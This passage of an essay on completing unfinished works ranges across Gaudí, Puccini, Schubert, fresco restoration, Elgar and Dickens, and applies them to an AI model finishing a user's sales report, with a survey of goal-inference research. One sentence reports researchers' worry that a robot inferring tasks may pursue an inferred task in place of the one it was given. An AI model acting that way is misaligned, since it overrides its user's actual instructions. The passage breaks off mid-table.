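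Gaudí left a drawing for the Passion façade and wanted it to look harsh and bare. The sculptor Josep Maria Subirachs accepted the commission in 1986 on condition that he could work in his own style rather than imitate Gaudí's. He did put a figure of Gaudí on the façade and model soldiers' helmets on the chimneys of Gaudí's Casa Milà, but his stiff, angular figures look nothing like the naturalistic ones on the Nativity façade. The critic Robert Hughes dismissed them as half-digested modernist clichés. In 1965, Le Corbusier, Joan Miró and others had signed a letter calling for building to stop, partly on the grounds that nobody could carry on so personal a work without Gaudí or his plans.

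The best defence of Subirachs comes from remarks attributed to Gaudí, that others would follow him and that the church's spirit must survive while its life depended on later generations. If the remarks are genuine, the owner expected later artists' work to be recognisable as their own. That answers the critics who wanted the work to stop in 1926, but it doesn't show that Gaudí would have liked Subirachs's figures, and I doubt anyone could show that.

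The central tower reached its full height of 172.5 metres in February 2026, the centenary year of Gaudí's death. The Glory façade, intended as the main entrance, is still unfinished.

### Two endings for *Turandot*

When Giacomo Puccini died in November 1924, he had finished his opera *Turandot* up to the death of Liù, a slave girl who kills herself to protect Prince Calaf. He left only sketches for the rest, in which Princess Turandot, who has had many suitors beheaded, has to fall in love with Calaf within minutes of Liù's death. Puccini had struggled with this change of heart for a long time and had repeatedly asked his librettists to rewrite the duet in which it happens.

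Franco Alfano finished the scene from the sketches and added music of his own where they ran out. He closed with a chorus on the melody of Calaf's aria "Nessun dorma". The conductor Arturo Toscanini thought there was too much Alfano in it, and about a hundred bars were cut. At the first performance, in April 1926, Toscanini stopped after Liù's death and told the audience that Puccini had died at this point. Later performances included the shortened ending, which opera houses have mostly used since. The cuts brought the score closer to what Puccini had left, but they also gave Turandot less time to change her mind, which worsened the problem Puccini had been trying to solve.

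Luciano Berio wrote another ending, which Riccardo Chailly first conducted in 2002. Berio used many of the sketches, but his harmonies are plainly those of a later composer. An orchestral passage after the kiss gives Turandot time to change. One sketch contains the words "poi Tristano" ("then Tristan"), so Berio included an allusion to Wagner's opera. His version ends quietly because he thought a public triumph so soon after Liù's death was false to the story.

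Berio's critics find his ending anticlimactic and unlike Puccini. His supporters can point to Puccini's dissatisfaction with the scene, but Puccini may have kept rewriting it only to make the planned ending work. The libretto he was setting ends in rejoicing, and he had wanted the love duet to be the high point of the opera. Berio may well have written the better scene, but the case that Puccini would have wanted it is much weaker.

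### Three kinds of approval

Finishers who improve a work often say that the owner would have approved. This can mean that the owner, given their actual beliefs and tastes, would accept the change on seeing it, or that they would accept it if they knew more or had thought longer. It can also mean that they ought to accept it because it is better, whatever they would in fact say. People who argue for improvement often start with the first claim and end up relying on the third.

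Gaudí's reported remarks support the first claim, though only for later contributions in general. Viollet-le-Duc's returning architect fits the second, since he has to learn the modern brief before he can agree. The philosopher Peter Railton similarly explained a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person would want for their actual self. Connie Rosati objected that information can change people so much that there may be no single informed self to consult. Restoration has the same problem, since a medieval architect who learned everything Viollet-le-Duc knew might agree with him only because he had become rather like Viollet-le-Duc.

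Berio's quiet ending rests mainly on the third claim. He had his own view of what the story required, but he could not tell from the sketches whether Puccini shared it.

For Mara's report, consider three changes.

| Change | Claim behind it | What it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the column headings when the East table runs onto a second page | She would approve now | Making the change |
| Adding a column for returned goods because West took back far more than the other regions | She would approve if she knew about West | Telling her about West and offering the column |
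| Ranking all the stores by sales because good reports do | She ought to approve | Arguing for the ranking |

Repeating the headings is safe because almost anyone finishing the table would do it, and nothing Mara has written suggests she would mind. The first claim can also justify more, including changes to North and South, but the assistant then needs correspondingly better evidence that she would accept them. A general belief that people like improved reports isn't enough, since it would justify almost any change.

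The column for returns is the strongest case for improvement. Suppose West took back a quarter of what it sold, while the other regions took back a twentieth. Mara's totals wouldn't show the difference, and if she hasn't studied West, she can't have decided to leave it out. She might want the column as soon as she heard about the returns. But the assistant can tell her about them in one sentence and let her decide, which Berio couldn't do with Puccini. If it changes all four tables because it predicts she would agree, it is using what she doesn't know as a reason to decide for her.

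The assistant may be right that a ranked table is more useful. That is worth telling Mara, and plainly if someone might close the wrong shop because of the report. But the table's usefulness isn't evidence that she agreed to the change, and she can hear the whole argument and still keep her stores in alphabetical order.

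## The case for adding little and leaving the gaps visible

An assistant that finishes Mara's report has to guess, whether it reproduces her plan or improves on it. Some finishers think a hidden guess does more harm than a gap. If the assistant calculates the East total with the wrong rule and enters it in Mara's format, the mistake looks like hers, and nobody has a reason to check it. On this view, a finisher should add only what the evidence supports, mark whatever it adds, and leave the rest unfinished.

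Cooke left the gaps in Mahler's Tenth partly visible by printing Mahler's short score beneath his own version. But only people who read the score can see what he added, and an audience hears an unbroken symphony.

### Berio's *Rendering*

Luciano Berio also wanted the audience to hear the gaps. Some years before he wrote his ending for *Turandot*, he made an orchestral piece, *Rendering* (1989–90), from the Schubert sketches that Newbould had completed. Berio says in *Rendering (author’s note)* that he decided to "restore and not complete nor reconstruct" them. He mocks musicologists who pretend to be Schubert and finish a symphony "as Schubert himself might have done", which was Newbould's stated aim. He modelled his approach on the modern restoration of frescoes, such as Giotto's at Assisi, where restorers revive the old colours without disguising the damage.

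Berio orchestrated what Schubert had sketched, using much the same instruments as the "Unfinished" Symphony and supplying missing inner and bass parts. Between the sketches he added very quiet, distant music of his own, made from fragments of the sketches and reminiscences of late Schubert. A celesta, a bell-like keyboard instrument that didn't exist in Schubert's time, introduces each of these passages. The final published score also includes Schubert's entire sketch in small type along the bottom of the pages, as Byrne Bodley explains in *Late style and the paradoxical poetics of the Schubert–Berio Renderings*.

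Berio was much stricter about marking his additions than about keeping them few. He found a counterpoint exercise among the sketches, couldn't resist orchestrating it, and worked it into the slow movement, though a student exercise is poor evidence of what Schubert wanted there. The celesta doesn't mark all of Berio's additions either, and a listener can't tell which inner parts in the Schubert passages are his.

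Newbould's more serious complaint is that Berio sometimes interrupts Schubert, even in the middle of a phrase, where the sketch has no gap. Listeners who take the celesta as the sign of a gap will then wrongly think Schubert's music breaks off there. How much was missing is open to argument. Mogoșan finds many joins absent, while the Hungarian National Philharmonic's *Rendering (Transcription by Luciano Berio)* describes the sketches as a continuous draft of all three movements. A finisher who leaves a gap is therefore claiming that the original material has one there, and may be wrong.

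Berio could answer that *Rendering* is his own homage to Schubert, so he may interrupt wherever he likes. That is a good defence of the piece, but it weakens the comparison with restoring a fresco.

### How restorers fill a hole in a painting

Ruskin would have left Schubert's sketches alone. In *The Seven Lamps of Architecture*, he calls restoration "a Lie from beginning to end" and says that people who can no longer keep a building standing should pull it down honestly rather than put up an imitation. He advised maintaining buildings so that they never need restoration, by putting a few sheets of lead on the roof and clearing dead leaves from the gutters. This is sensible advice for a finished building, but it doesn't help with a work that was never complete.

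Cesare Brandi became director of Italy's new central restoration institute in 1938, and after the war he had to decide how to treat damaged frescoes across the country. As Burnett (2010) explains in *Facing the Unknown*, Brandi thought restorers could make two opposite mistakes. Some painted in the missing parts so well that nobody could see the join. Brandi regarded this as forgery, and thought a more skilful match made it worse. Others repaired the surface and left the holes bare, which was honest, but viewers noticed the damage and could no longer take in the picture.

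Brandi wanted restorers to recover the image as a whole, while keeping any addition "within the strictest limitations" and recognisable to everyone (translation given in Occelli, 2019, *The tradition of Brandi*). Between 1947 and the mid-1950s, his staff worked out a technique for this called *tratteggio*, Italian for hatching. The restorer fills the hole with fine, straight, parallel strokes that never overlap, and doesn't blend colours on the surface. From a distance the strokes merge and the picture looks complete, but up close anyone can see which part is new. The restorers worked in watercolour so that their successors could remove the additions.

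Burnett's main example is Duccio's *Maestà* of 1311, which had lost a narrow strip of patterned cloth beside the Madonna. Because the pattern repeats, the restorers could be fairly sure what had been there, but they still filled the gap with hatching. On a damaged work by Perugino, restorers used coloured hatching for the architecture but plain grey for the lost figures and faces. Presumably they could work out the missing architecture from what survived, but couldn't do the same for the faces.

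Visible repair has since gone out of fashion. Restorers used a freer kind of hatching to fill the losses in Cimabue's *Crucifix* after the 1966 Florence flood badly damaged it, and many people now look at the result with horror. Even in Italy, restorers routinely make invisible repairs again. Many still consider themselves Brandi's heirs and share his concern that repairs should be reversible. Reversibility protects the painting, but it doesn't help a visitor tell an invisible repair from the original brushwork.

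For buildings, the best-known rule is in the Venice Charter of 1964. Paul Philippot, who drafted its preface, knew Brandi's policies well, according to *Observations on Concepts in the Venice Charter*. Under Article 9, restoration "must stop at the point where conjecture begins", but indispensable extra work is allowed if it is distinct from the original architecture. For example, a church needs a roof even if nobody knows what the old one looked like. The rule therefore depends a good deal on what counts as indispensable, and to judge that, a restorer has to know what the building is for.

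### *The Pale King*

An editor who arranges an author's pages also adds to the work, and these additions are harder to mark than brushstrokes. When the novelist David Foster Wallace died in 2008, he left a neat stack of twelve chapters on his desk, about 250 pages of what was to be a much longer novel. Commonweal reports that he also left disks and notebooks full of further chapters and notes, but no outline. Michael Pietsch, who had edited Wallace's *Infinite Jest*, set out to assemble "the best version" he could find in these papers. The result, *The Pale King*, appeared in 2011 as "an unfinished novel".

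Pietsch's main contribution was choosing and ordering the pieces. Many were already polished, but Wallace had left no plan for the whole and wanted the book to be non-linear, according to TriQuarterly. Pietsch used *Infinite Jest* as his guide. In an interview excerpted by The Howling Fantods, he pointed out that its readers don't meet all the characters until some 350 pages in. Like Newbould's reliance on Schubert's habits, relying on the earlier novel risked missing anything new in the unfinished work.

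Hering's *Too Much and Too Little* (2016) quotes a June 2005 note in which Wallace warned himself against treating his old material as a puzzle whose pieces all had to fit. He wrote that the book had to be "started afresh". Soon afterwards he found a new way of joining the drafts, and he kept working until 2007, so the note isn't his final view. But it shows that a book can consist of the author's own pages and still be one he didn't intend. Chapter 36, about a boy who tries to kiss every part of his own body, began as a story in 1997. Wallace tried to combine it with several other pieces and never made it fit fully with the rest of the novel. In the published book it has a fixed place like any other chapter.

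The subtitle and a prefatory note warn readers about all this, although The Nation's *The Children's Hospital* finds even "unfinished novel" too generous and the note more candid. Wallace's papers are open to the public at the Harry Ransom Center in Texas, where Hering could compare the drafts with Pietsch's version, but most readers will have only the book.

### Elgar's request

Sometimes the owner asks for the work to stay unfinished. The BBC commissioned a third symphony from Edward Elgar in 1932, but he fell ill with cancer and left only about 140 pages of sketches. *Unfinished business* (Pappenheim, 1997) recounts that on his deathbed Elgar told his friend, the violinist W. H. Reed, "Don't let anyone tinker with it," and added that Reed had better burn it. Reed took the burning as only a suggestion, but he promised that nobody would tinker with the symphony. In 1936 he published facsimiles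 of more than a third of the sketches.

Elgar's trustees at first kept close to Reed's promise. In the mid-1990s they allowed Anthony Payne, a composer who had puzzled over the sketches for some twenty years, to present them in a BBC programme as long as he didn't extend or elaborate them. In early 1997 they commissioned him to complete the symphony. The Elgar Society's *Symphony No 3, op 88* (2014) explains that copyright in the sketches would end in 2004. After that the trustees could no longer stop anyone from finishing the work, so they preferred to choose who would finish it while they still could.

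This was a reasonable way to protect the music, but it doesn't show that Elgar would have agreed. Payne tried to answer the request itself. He thought Elgar had made it in despair, when his music was out of fashion, and had feared that a poor completion would damage his reputation further. Elgar had placed no such ban on his unfinished opera. He had also turned down an offer of help from Eric Fenby, Delius's assistant, and Fenby later suggested that Elgar might have had him in mind when he made the request. Payne added that if Elgar had wanted the sketches burnt, he should have burnt them himself, but that seems too much to expect of a man dying in a nursing home.

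*Elgar/Payne Symphony No 3* (Kennedy, 2014) quotes a remark that is better evidence. Elgar once said that if he couldn't complete the symphony, somebody would complete it or write a better one "in fifty or five hundred years". He may have been resigned to a completion, but this prediction doesn't show that he permitted one.

In March 1997 Payne said that much of the first movement, adagio and finale was missing, and that these gaps would always prevent a convincing completion along the lines of Mahler's Tenth. Eleven months later the BBC Symphony Orchestra gave the first public performance of all four movements. Kennedy, who admires the result, estimates that Payne wrote more than half the finale. Elgar left no clue to how it should end, so Payne took the idea for his ending from a movement of Elgar's *Nursery Suite*. The title credits Payne with elaborating the sketches, but the printed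 score doesn't mark which passages are Elgar's, not even the four he had fully orchestrated.

### The blank part of Haring's canvas

Elgar's sketches needed more music, but Keith Haring left most of his *Unfinished Painting* (1989) blank on purpose. Black and white figures and patterns on a purple ground fill the upper left quarter, then break off. A few streaks of purple run down the empty canvas below. Haring had AIDS and died in 1990, aged 31. The blank area stands for the lives the epidemic cut short.

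On 31 December 2023, a user of the social network X posted a version of Keith Haring's unfinished painting in which an AI image generator had filled the whole canvas. The caption, which Abir Pothi's *A Poignant Social Commentary* reproduces, read "Now using AI we can complete what he couldn't finish!" The post drew an angry response in the new year. The artist Brooke Peachley told Hyperallergic, for its article *Ethical Questions Arise After AI “Completes” Keith Haring Painting*, that filling the canvas negated its meaning and insulted the people who had died. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. ‘Completes’ Keith Haring’s Intentionally Unfinished Painting* reports that Tina Tallon, who studies AI and the arts, called it disrespectful to them and to those who had lost friends. Hyperallergic suspected that the user had posted the image to provoke people.

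Peachley also objected that a program can't feel the weight of what it is doing, and that this one couldn't even draw Haring's human figures. But her main complaint would also apply to a gifted painter who filled the canvas by hand. The generator continued the pattern it had, much as the restorers continued Duccio's cloth. The Haring case is different because of the painting's title and the story behind it, neither of which is visible in the paint.

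### What Mara gets

Mara typed "East and West to do", so she plainly wants that gap filled. Occelli notes that Brandi treated manufactured objects differently from works of art, because the point of repairing them is to make them work again. A visitor can enjoy the *Maestà* with a visibly new strip of cloth. Mara's report is more like a manufactured object, because a director can't use it to compare four regions until it has all four totals.

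Leaving both totals blank and asking about returned goods would be honest, but Mara would still have to do the part that needs thought. Newbould's complaint about Berio would also apply, because Mara's draft already shows a rule for the totals and doesn't really break off there.

A more useful approach is modeled on hatching. The assistant fills in the two totals by Mara's rule, shades them, and adds a comment giving the rule's source. The report looks complete at a glance, but Mara can see which figures to check when she looks closely. If a store in West closed halfway through the period, the assistant gives the recorded sales and leaves open how to treat them, like the grey faces in the Perugino. It doesn't add a comparison of the regions, because Mara may have left that out on purpose and the report works without it.

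If the assistant shaded every cell it had filled, Mara couldn't pick out the doubtful figures. It can instead note in one line at the top that East and West are new, and shade only the figures it doubts. She will still want to remove the shading before the director sees the report. If she is in a hurry, she may clear it all at once without reading the comments, and the guesses will then go out unmarked under her name.

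## How far intent can be inferred from partial work

An assistant that shades only the figures it doubts has to work out how much to doubt them. Reproduction requires a similar inference, because nobody can carry out a plan without first working out what it was. Cooke and Newbould used their judgment for this and didn't quantify their confidence. Cognitive scientists and computer scientists have a more explicit method, which treats inferring what a person wants as a probability problem.

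### Working backwards from what someone did

Researchers call the method *Bayesian goal inference*. The observer lists the goals a person might have and gives each one a *prior*, its probability before the observer looks at the evidence. The observer then asks how likely the person would have been to act as they did if they had that goal. This is the *likelihood*. Multiplying the two, and scaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the *posterior*, the probability of each goal after seeing the evidence:

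P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the vertical bar means "given".

To calculate the likelihood, the observer needs a theory of how people act on their goals. If people always took the best available step, a single clumsy one would rule a goal out. Researchers therefore usually assume that people tend to do what serves their goal but sometimes don't. A common way to write this is the Boltzmann formula, which comes from physics:

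P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′, g))

The left side is the probability that a person with goal *g* takes action *a* in situation *s*. *Q* is a score for how well the action serves the goal, allowing for the effort it takes. The function exp raises the number *e*, about 2.72, to the power in the brackets, so an action with a higher score gets more weight. Dividing by the sum Σ over every action *a′* the person could have taken makes the probabilities add up to one. β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better action. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely, and when it is very large, the person almost always takes the best one. If one of two actions scores a point higher than the other, a person with a β of 1 takes it about 73% of the time, and a person with a β of 3 about 95%.

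*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes this as a widely used choice that can account for unsystematic departures from the best action. It is less suitable for someone who makes the same mistake every time.

### The numbers for Mara's totals

Mara might want gross sales, or net sales, which subtract returns. Her total for North does not subtract them. The numbers below are invented.

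Suppose the assistant knows that reports like this one usually give net sales. Before opening the file, it assigns a probability of 0.7 to Mara wanting net sales and 0.3 to her wanting gross sales. It estimates a 0.95 probability that she would leave returns out if she wanted gross sales, and a 0.1 probability that she would forget to subtract them if she wanted net sales.

| What Mara wants | Prior | Chance of leaving returns out | Prior × chance | Posterior |
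|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross sales | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.80 |
| Net sales | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.070 | 0.20 |

The two products add up to 0.355, and 0.285 is about 80% of that. The hypothesis that was less likely at first is now the more likely one after a single table, because someone who wants gross sales is nine and a half times as likely to produce that table as someone who doesn't.

South's total also leaves out the returns. If the assistant treats this as independent evidence, it multiplies by the same chances again, and the posterior for gross sales rises to about 0.97. But Mara may have made the South table by copying North and changing the figures. In that case South would have left out the returns whatever she wanted, so the omission adds no evidence and the posterior stays at 0.80. If the assistant thinks she was equally likely to have copied the table or made the choice afresh,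 the posterior is about 0.88.

The difference matters because a posterior of 0.97 means about a 3% chance of being wrong, while 0.80 means a 20% chance. The case for reproduction relied heavily on choices that Mara had made the same way twice, but copying one table from the other would also explain that repetition. If both tables have the same stray space in a heading, she probably did copy one from the other, and a version history could show it directly.

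The prior also matters. An assistant that started with a probability of 0.1 for gross sales would reach only 0.51 after seeing North, while one that started at 0.5 would reach 0.90. They could agree about what the table shows and still disagree about what Mara intended, because they started with different ideas about sales reports. This resembles Fish's objection to Dworkin but is milder, because further independent evidence would bring the two assistants closer together.

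### Learning from failed attempts

Even small children seem to recognize what a person was trying to do when the person fails to do it. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds in four groups of ten. He used five objects made in his laboratory, so no child could have played with them before. One group watched an adult do something with each object, such as pull a small dumbbell apart. A second group watched the adult try and fail three times with each object. With the dumbbell, for example, the adult's hand slipped off one end as he pulled. He didn't comment on the failures or make a face. The other two groups were controls who saw neither the act nor an attempt at it.

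Each child then had 20 seconds with the object. The children who had seen only failed attempts did what the adult had been trying to do. In a second experiment, a mechanical device made the same movements as the adult's hand, and children who watched it didn't carry out the intended acts.

Somebody could work this out by comparing how likely the attempts would be under different goals. One object was a box with a button, which the adult tried to press with a stick. He missed to the left, then to the right, then too high. Somebody aiming at the button might well miss like this, but somebody who only wanted to tap the lid would be unlikely to hit three places around the button. The children had an advantage over Mara's assistant because they watched the attempts, while a draft often shows only the last one.

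People also plan badly. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, argue that the Boltzmann formula doesn't capture this because it treats errors as random slips in individual actions. They modelled a person who looks a limited distance ahead, acts on that partial plan, and then plans again. In one of their puzzles, a player in a maze wants one of three gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. One player uses a key on the nearest door and can then no longer reach the blue gem. An observer who assumed that people always choose achievable goals would rule out the blue gem, but the researchers' program correctly inferred that the player wanted it.

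They also compared the program with eight people who watched ten of these games, six of them badly planned or failed. The program's guesses correlated at 0.89 with the average human guess, against 0.51 for a standard program based on the Boltzmann formula. In one game, the player turned back to fetch a key needed for the blue gem. The Boltzmann program kept rating the yellow gem as the more likely goal because it treated the retreat as a fairly likely random error.

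Three quarters of the way through games played by five human players, the program ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in a game of spelling words with blocks. These are good results for such an early study, but the program had the complete list of possible goals from the start: three gems in the maze and five words in the spelling game.

Mara's assistant has no list of her possible intentions, so it has to generate them itself. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a program that does this. When a player puts the letter "i" on top of the letter "n", the program proposes "pink" as a word the player may be spelling, then tests it against later moves. This helps, but the program can still only weigh the candidates it has generated. Mara's totals might follow a rule that is neither gross nor net, such as leaving out only the returns from online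 orders. If they do, and the assistant never considers that rule, it will divide all of its confidence between gross and net, which are both wrong.

### What a finished state reveals

Mara's file mostly shows the state she left her work in, with little record of how she got there. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) asks what a robot can learn about a person's preferences from the state of a room she has been using. In the main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. The vase is unbroken even though Alice has been walking around the room. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot infers that she does care and goes around it.

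Their program considers different preferences Alice might have. For each, it adds up the probabilities of all the action sequences that could have left the room in its present state, using the Boltzmann formula for each step. It then looks for the preferences that make that state most probable. In another test, the robot had no instructions. It saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more.

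The program failed when Alice's route had never gone near the vase, because an intact vase was then no evidence of what she wanted. The robot gave the vase almost no value and walked through it. Similarly, if no store in North or South closed during the period, an assistant can't tell from Mara's tables how she would treat the West store that did.

The answer also depended on how long the program assumed Alice had been working. Two apples picked in a few minutes suggest that she wants apples, but if she has had time to pick many more, they suggest that she hardly cares. Likewise, if Mara's report has no comparison, that is stronger evidence that she doesn't want one if she has worked on it all week than if she started ten minutes ago.

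These were small grid worlds, and the researchers gave the program the rules of each world and the features that might matter to Alice. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to simulated robot bodies by training models to reconstruct the past. The program could reproduce a skill from a single snapshot, but each snapshot came from a simulated body performing the skill as well as possible, and drafts are seldom that good. Shah and colleagues also worry that a robot that learns tasks this way may carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given. This worry applies to the apples.

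People can infer more from an arrangement if they think somebody made it to help them. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to place identical keys on trays so that a stranger could tell which door each key opened, then asked 50 others to work out the matches. In one room, the key lay on a tray halfway between two doors, so distance didn't indicate which one it opened. The guessers still favoured the second door, presumably because a helpful person would have used a tray on the left for the first. A model that included this reasoning had a correlation of 0.949 with the guessers' ratings. A model that used only distance reached 0.906, so most of the guesses didn't require reasoning about what a helpful person would do.

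How much we can infer from the note "East and West to do" in Mara's file depends on whom she wrote it for. If it was for the assistant, its brevity suggests that she wanted nothing unusual, since she would have mentioned a change of format. If it was a reminder to herself, its brevity suggests much less, because she wouldn't need to write down what she already knew.

### Building a house from its first few blocks

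The assistant in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) helps a person build a house in the game Minecraft without being shown the design, so it has to infer the person's goal. The person sees the design as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. With ten types of block and a grid of 1,100 positions, there are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies of this kind.

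The assistant continually estimates which type of block belongs in each position and predicts what the person will do next. It then searches for moves that are likely to bring the building closer to the design. It can do this because real houses are a tiny, orderly part of what the grid allows, and training on many other houses gave it a strong prior. For example, once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant digs out the rest.

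With a simulated partner, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the partner had to place or break from 245 to 179. Another assistant, which was trained to work like an autocomplete program and acted only when it was confident of the person's next move, built about 2%. In a study, 16 people needed significantly fewer actions with the main assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such a helper.

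Building a quarter of the house helps a lot, but leaves most of the work undone. Digging a foundation takes little knowledge of the design, while the final decorations take a great deal. Similarly, the assistant hardly needs to know Mara's plan for her report to look up which stores are in East, but it would need to know much more to write a conclusion she would accept.

The players also kept giving the assistant evidence of what they wanted. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the others. Participants were impressed by how well it learned from such corrections. If Mara is on a plane, she can't correct her assistant this way.

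The study also gives a reason to be careful with the Boltzmann formula. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one simulated person to build roughly as the formula describes. After three minutes it had finished 79% of a house, compared with 25% for real people. It also predicted their individual moves poorly, and the assistants trained with it were among the worst. A simulated person that combined planning with imitation of real players worked much better. For Mara's totals, this suggests the assistant should base the 0.1 on how often people who want net sales forget the returns, if it can find out, rather than on how a sensible person ought to behave.

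### What a week of screenshots shows

An assistant with access to Mara's computer wouldn't have to rely on the draft. Two studies from 2026 used screenshots to infer the reasons for people's actions, so they are more relevant to her aim than to her plan.

For *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of 14 people for a week. Their system, Tempo, groups clicks and searches into actions, actions into activities, and activities into long-term goals. It also uses what users write about their circumstances at the start. Participants rated the inferred goals for accuracy on a scale from −3 to +3, and gave 80% of them at least +1.

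Without the self-descriptions, the system's accuracy was almost the same, at 79%, but the share of goals that participants rated positively for reflecting their priorities fell from 87% to 73%. The self-descriptions helped the system distinguish what mattered to participants from what they merely happened to do. They could also mislead it. One participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer." In another case, the system saw a researcher dealing with ethics paperwork and paper coordination and concluded that the researcher was trying to become better known in the field.

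Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, used 174 ratings to compare statements about nine people's motives with plainer observations about them. The statements about motives scored higher for revealing something important about the person (1.17 against −0.37). They scored slightly lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72), but that difference could have been due to chance. When the system treated one man's cooking with friends as a problem for his research, he wondered, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" He agreed that cooking and research competed for his time, but not that this was bad.

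In both studies, the participants rated the statements after reading them. This is a reasonable test, since nobody knows their goals better than they do. But some participants said the systems had expressed things they had not put into words themselves. The ratings can't show whether the participants already had these goals or the systems suggested them, which Ram and colleagues warn can happen.

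In a second test with 12 other people, Zhao and colleagues used the inferred motives to propose tasks for an AI agent. Participants gave these proposals an average of 4.60 out of 7 for meeting their underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for proposals based only on the task. They rated the two kinds equally useful for the immediate task. If the same holds for Mara, knowing her aim might help the assistant suggest something worthwhile, such as a column for returns, without making it any better at filling in East and West.

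### The mystery of Edwin Drood

Some fragments fit several plans, even when read carefully. When Charles Dickens died in 1870, he had written about half of *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*. Edwin disappears after dinner with his uncle, John Jasper, who is in love with Edwin's fiancée. Readers have argued ever since about whether Jasper killed him or Edwin escaped and would have come back in the second half. Baker sets out both endings in *Was Edwin Drood murdered?* and is sure that Jasper killed him.

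The best evidence comes from outside the book. Dickens's friend John Forster reported in *The Life of Charles Dickens* what Dickens had told him about the plot. Roberts, in *Drood, Dead and Digging It*, quotes the beginning of this account, which describes a story about "the murder of a nephew by his uncle". According to Forster, Jasper would throw the body into lime, but a gold ring Edwin was carrying would survive and identify the victim, the place and the murderer. Rosa was to marry another character, Tartar. Forster says Dickens told him all this before writing any of the book.

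The same arithmetic shows how much such testimony can add. Suppose a reader of the fragment thinks there is a 0.6 chance that Dickens planned a murder. If he did, the probability that he would tell a close friend like Forster might be 0.8. If he meant Edwin to survive, he might still have told Forster that he planned a murder, either to protect the secret or because he changed his mind later. If the probability of that is 0.1, Forster's account raises the chance of murder to 0.92. If the reader thinks Dickens would have misled a friend more readily, with a probability of 0.4, the account raises the chance only to 0.75.

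Davis, in *Critical Companion to Charles Dickens*, notes that Forster's account fits the surviving chapters, which point to Edwin as the victim and Jasper as the murderer. A careful reader could therefore have identified the culprit without Forster. But Dickens had told Forster that the story's originality would lie in its last chapters, where Jasper, in the condemned cell, would go over his own crime as if somebody else had committed it. Someone finishing the novel from the fragment alone might have convicted the right man and still missed the ending Dickens most wanted to write.

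Even elaborate theories draw on Forster. In *The Two Scrooges*, Wilson links Jasper's crime to the Thugs of India, who believed that killing a man who carried gold would bring misfortune. On this reading, the ring is Jasper's fatal mistake. Wilson's evidence that the ring would identify the body comes from what Dickens told Forster.

Mara might have told a colleague on Monday that the director wanted gross sales. That one message could be better evidence of what she intended than a hundred tables copied from the first.

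### Undecided owners and changed minds

One critic who wrote about *Drood* for years came to believe that Dickens himself hadn't known how the story would end. Forster's testimony counts against this, but it is easy to overlook the possibility that an owner hadn't decided. The calculation for Mara left it out, because it allowed only for gross and net sales and so assumed she had chosen one.

Suppose the assistant adds a third hypothesis, that Mara never thought about returns, and gives it a prior of 0.3. It divides the remaining 0.7 between gross and net sales in the same ratio as before, so they start at 0.21 and 0.49. Someone who hadn't thought about returns would probably leave them out, because that is less work, so the assistant puts the chance of that at 0.8. After it sees North, the most likely explanation is that Mara never thought about returns, with a probability of 0.49. The probability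 that she decided on gross sales is 0.41.

The evidence for gross over net is as strong as it was. But the assistant had assumed that the owner intended one or the other, when the owner may not have decided, and studying the table more closely would not have revealed this. The researchers who tested goal inference on gems, words and houses avoided this problem by giving every player a definite goal.

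The goals in those games also stayed the same until the end, while goals in ordinary work often change. Molinaro and colleagues point out that people refine and reorder their goals as they learn more. A participant in the study by Zhao and colleagues, who had used the system during her spring break, said its statements described who she was that week, which wasn't how she saw herself.

A draft has the same weakness, because it records what the owner wanted when they wrote it. Forster's account has it too, since Dickens could have changed the plot in any chapter he wrote afterwards. If Mara finished North and South on Monday and the director asked her for net sales on Tuesday, the file would look the same on Wednesday as it did on Monday. The assistant might correctly infer that she had wanted gross sales and still give her two more totals that she had to redo.

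## What partial code settles and what it leaves open

Unlike Mara with most of her report, a programmer who leaves a function half written can often state exactly what the finished function must do, in a form that a computer can check. Computer scientists have therefore been able to develop precise methods for finishing programs. These methods differ in what they use as a statement of the programmer's intent, and each relies on guesses about the rest.

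### Programs with holes

In *sketching*, the programmer writes the parts of a program they are sure of and types two question marks wherever they would rather not work out a detail. They also supply a specification, which can be a set of tests or a simpler, slower program that the finished one must match. The computer then tries to fill in the missing details so that the program meets the specification.

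*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2013) describes a programmer who half remembers a trick for finding the rightmost zero in a binary number. They know that the trick adds constants and uses a negation and an "and", but they don't remember which constants. They write a sketch with holes where the constants should go, and the computer fills them in less than a second. The sketch is a plan, and the specification states part of the aim. If no way of filling the holes meets the specification, the computer reports this, and the programmer learns that the plan won't achieve the aim.

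Some sketches have more than 2<sup>300</sup> possible completions, too many to try one by one. Solar-Lezama's method, *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, divides the work between a solver and a checker. The solver proposes values that work for a short list of inputs. The checker then searches for any other input on which those values fail. If it finds one, that input joins the list and the solver tries again.

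Suppose the programmer writes *a* × *x* + *b*, leaving *a* and *b* as holes, and requires the result to equal *x* + *x* + 1 for every *x*. The list of inputs starts with 0.

| Round | Inputs on the list | What they require | Solver's proposal | Checker's result |
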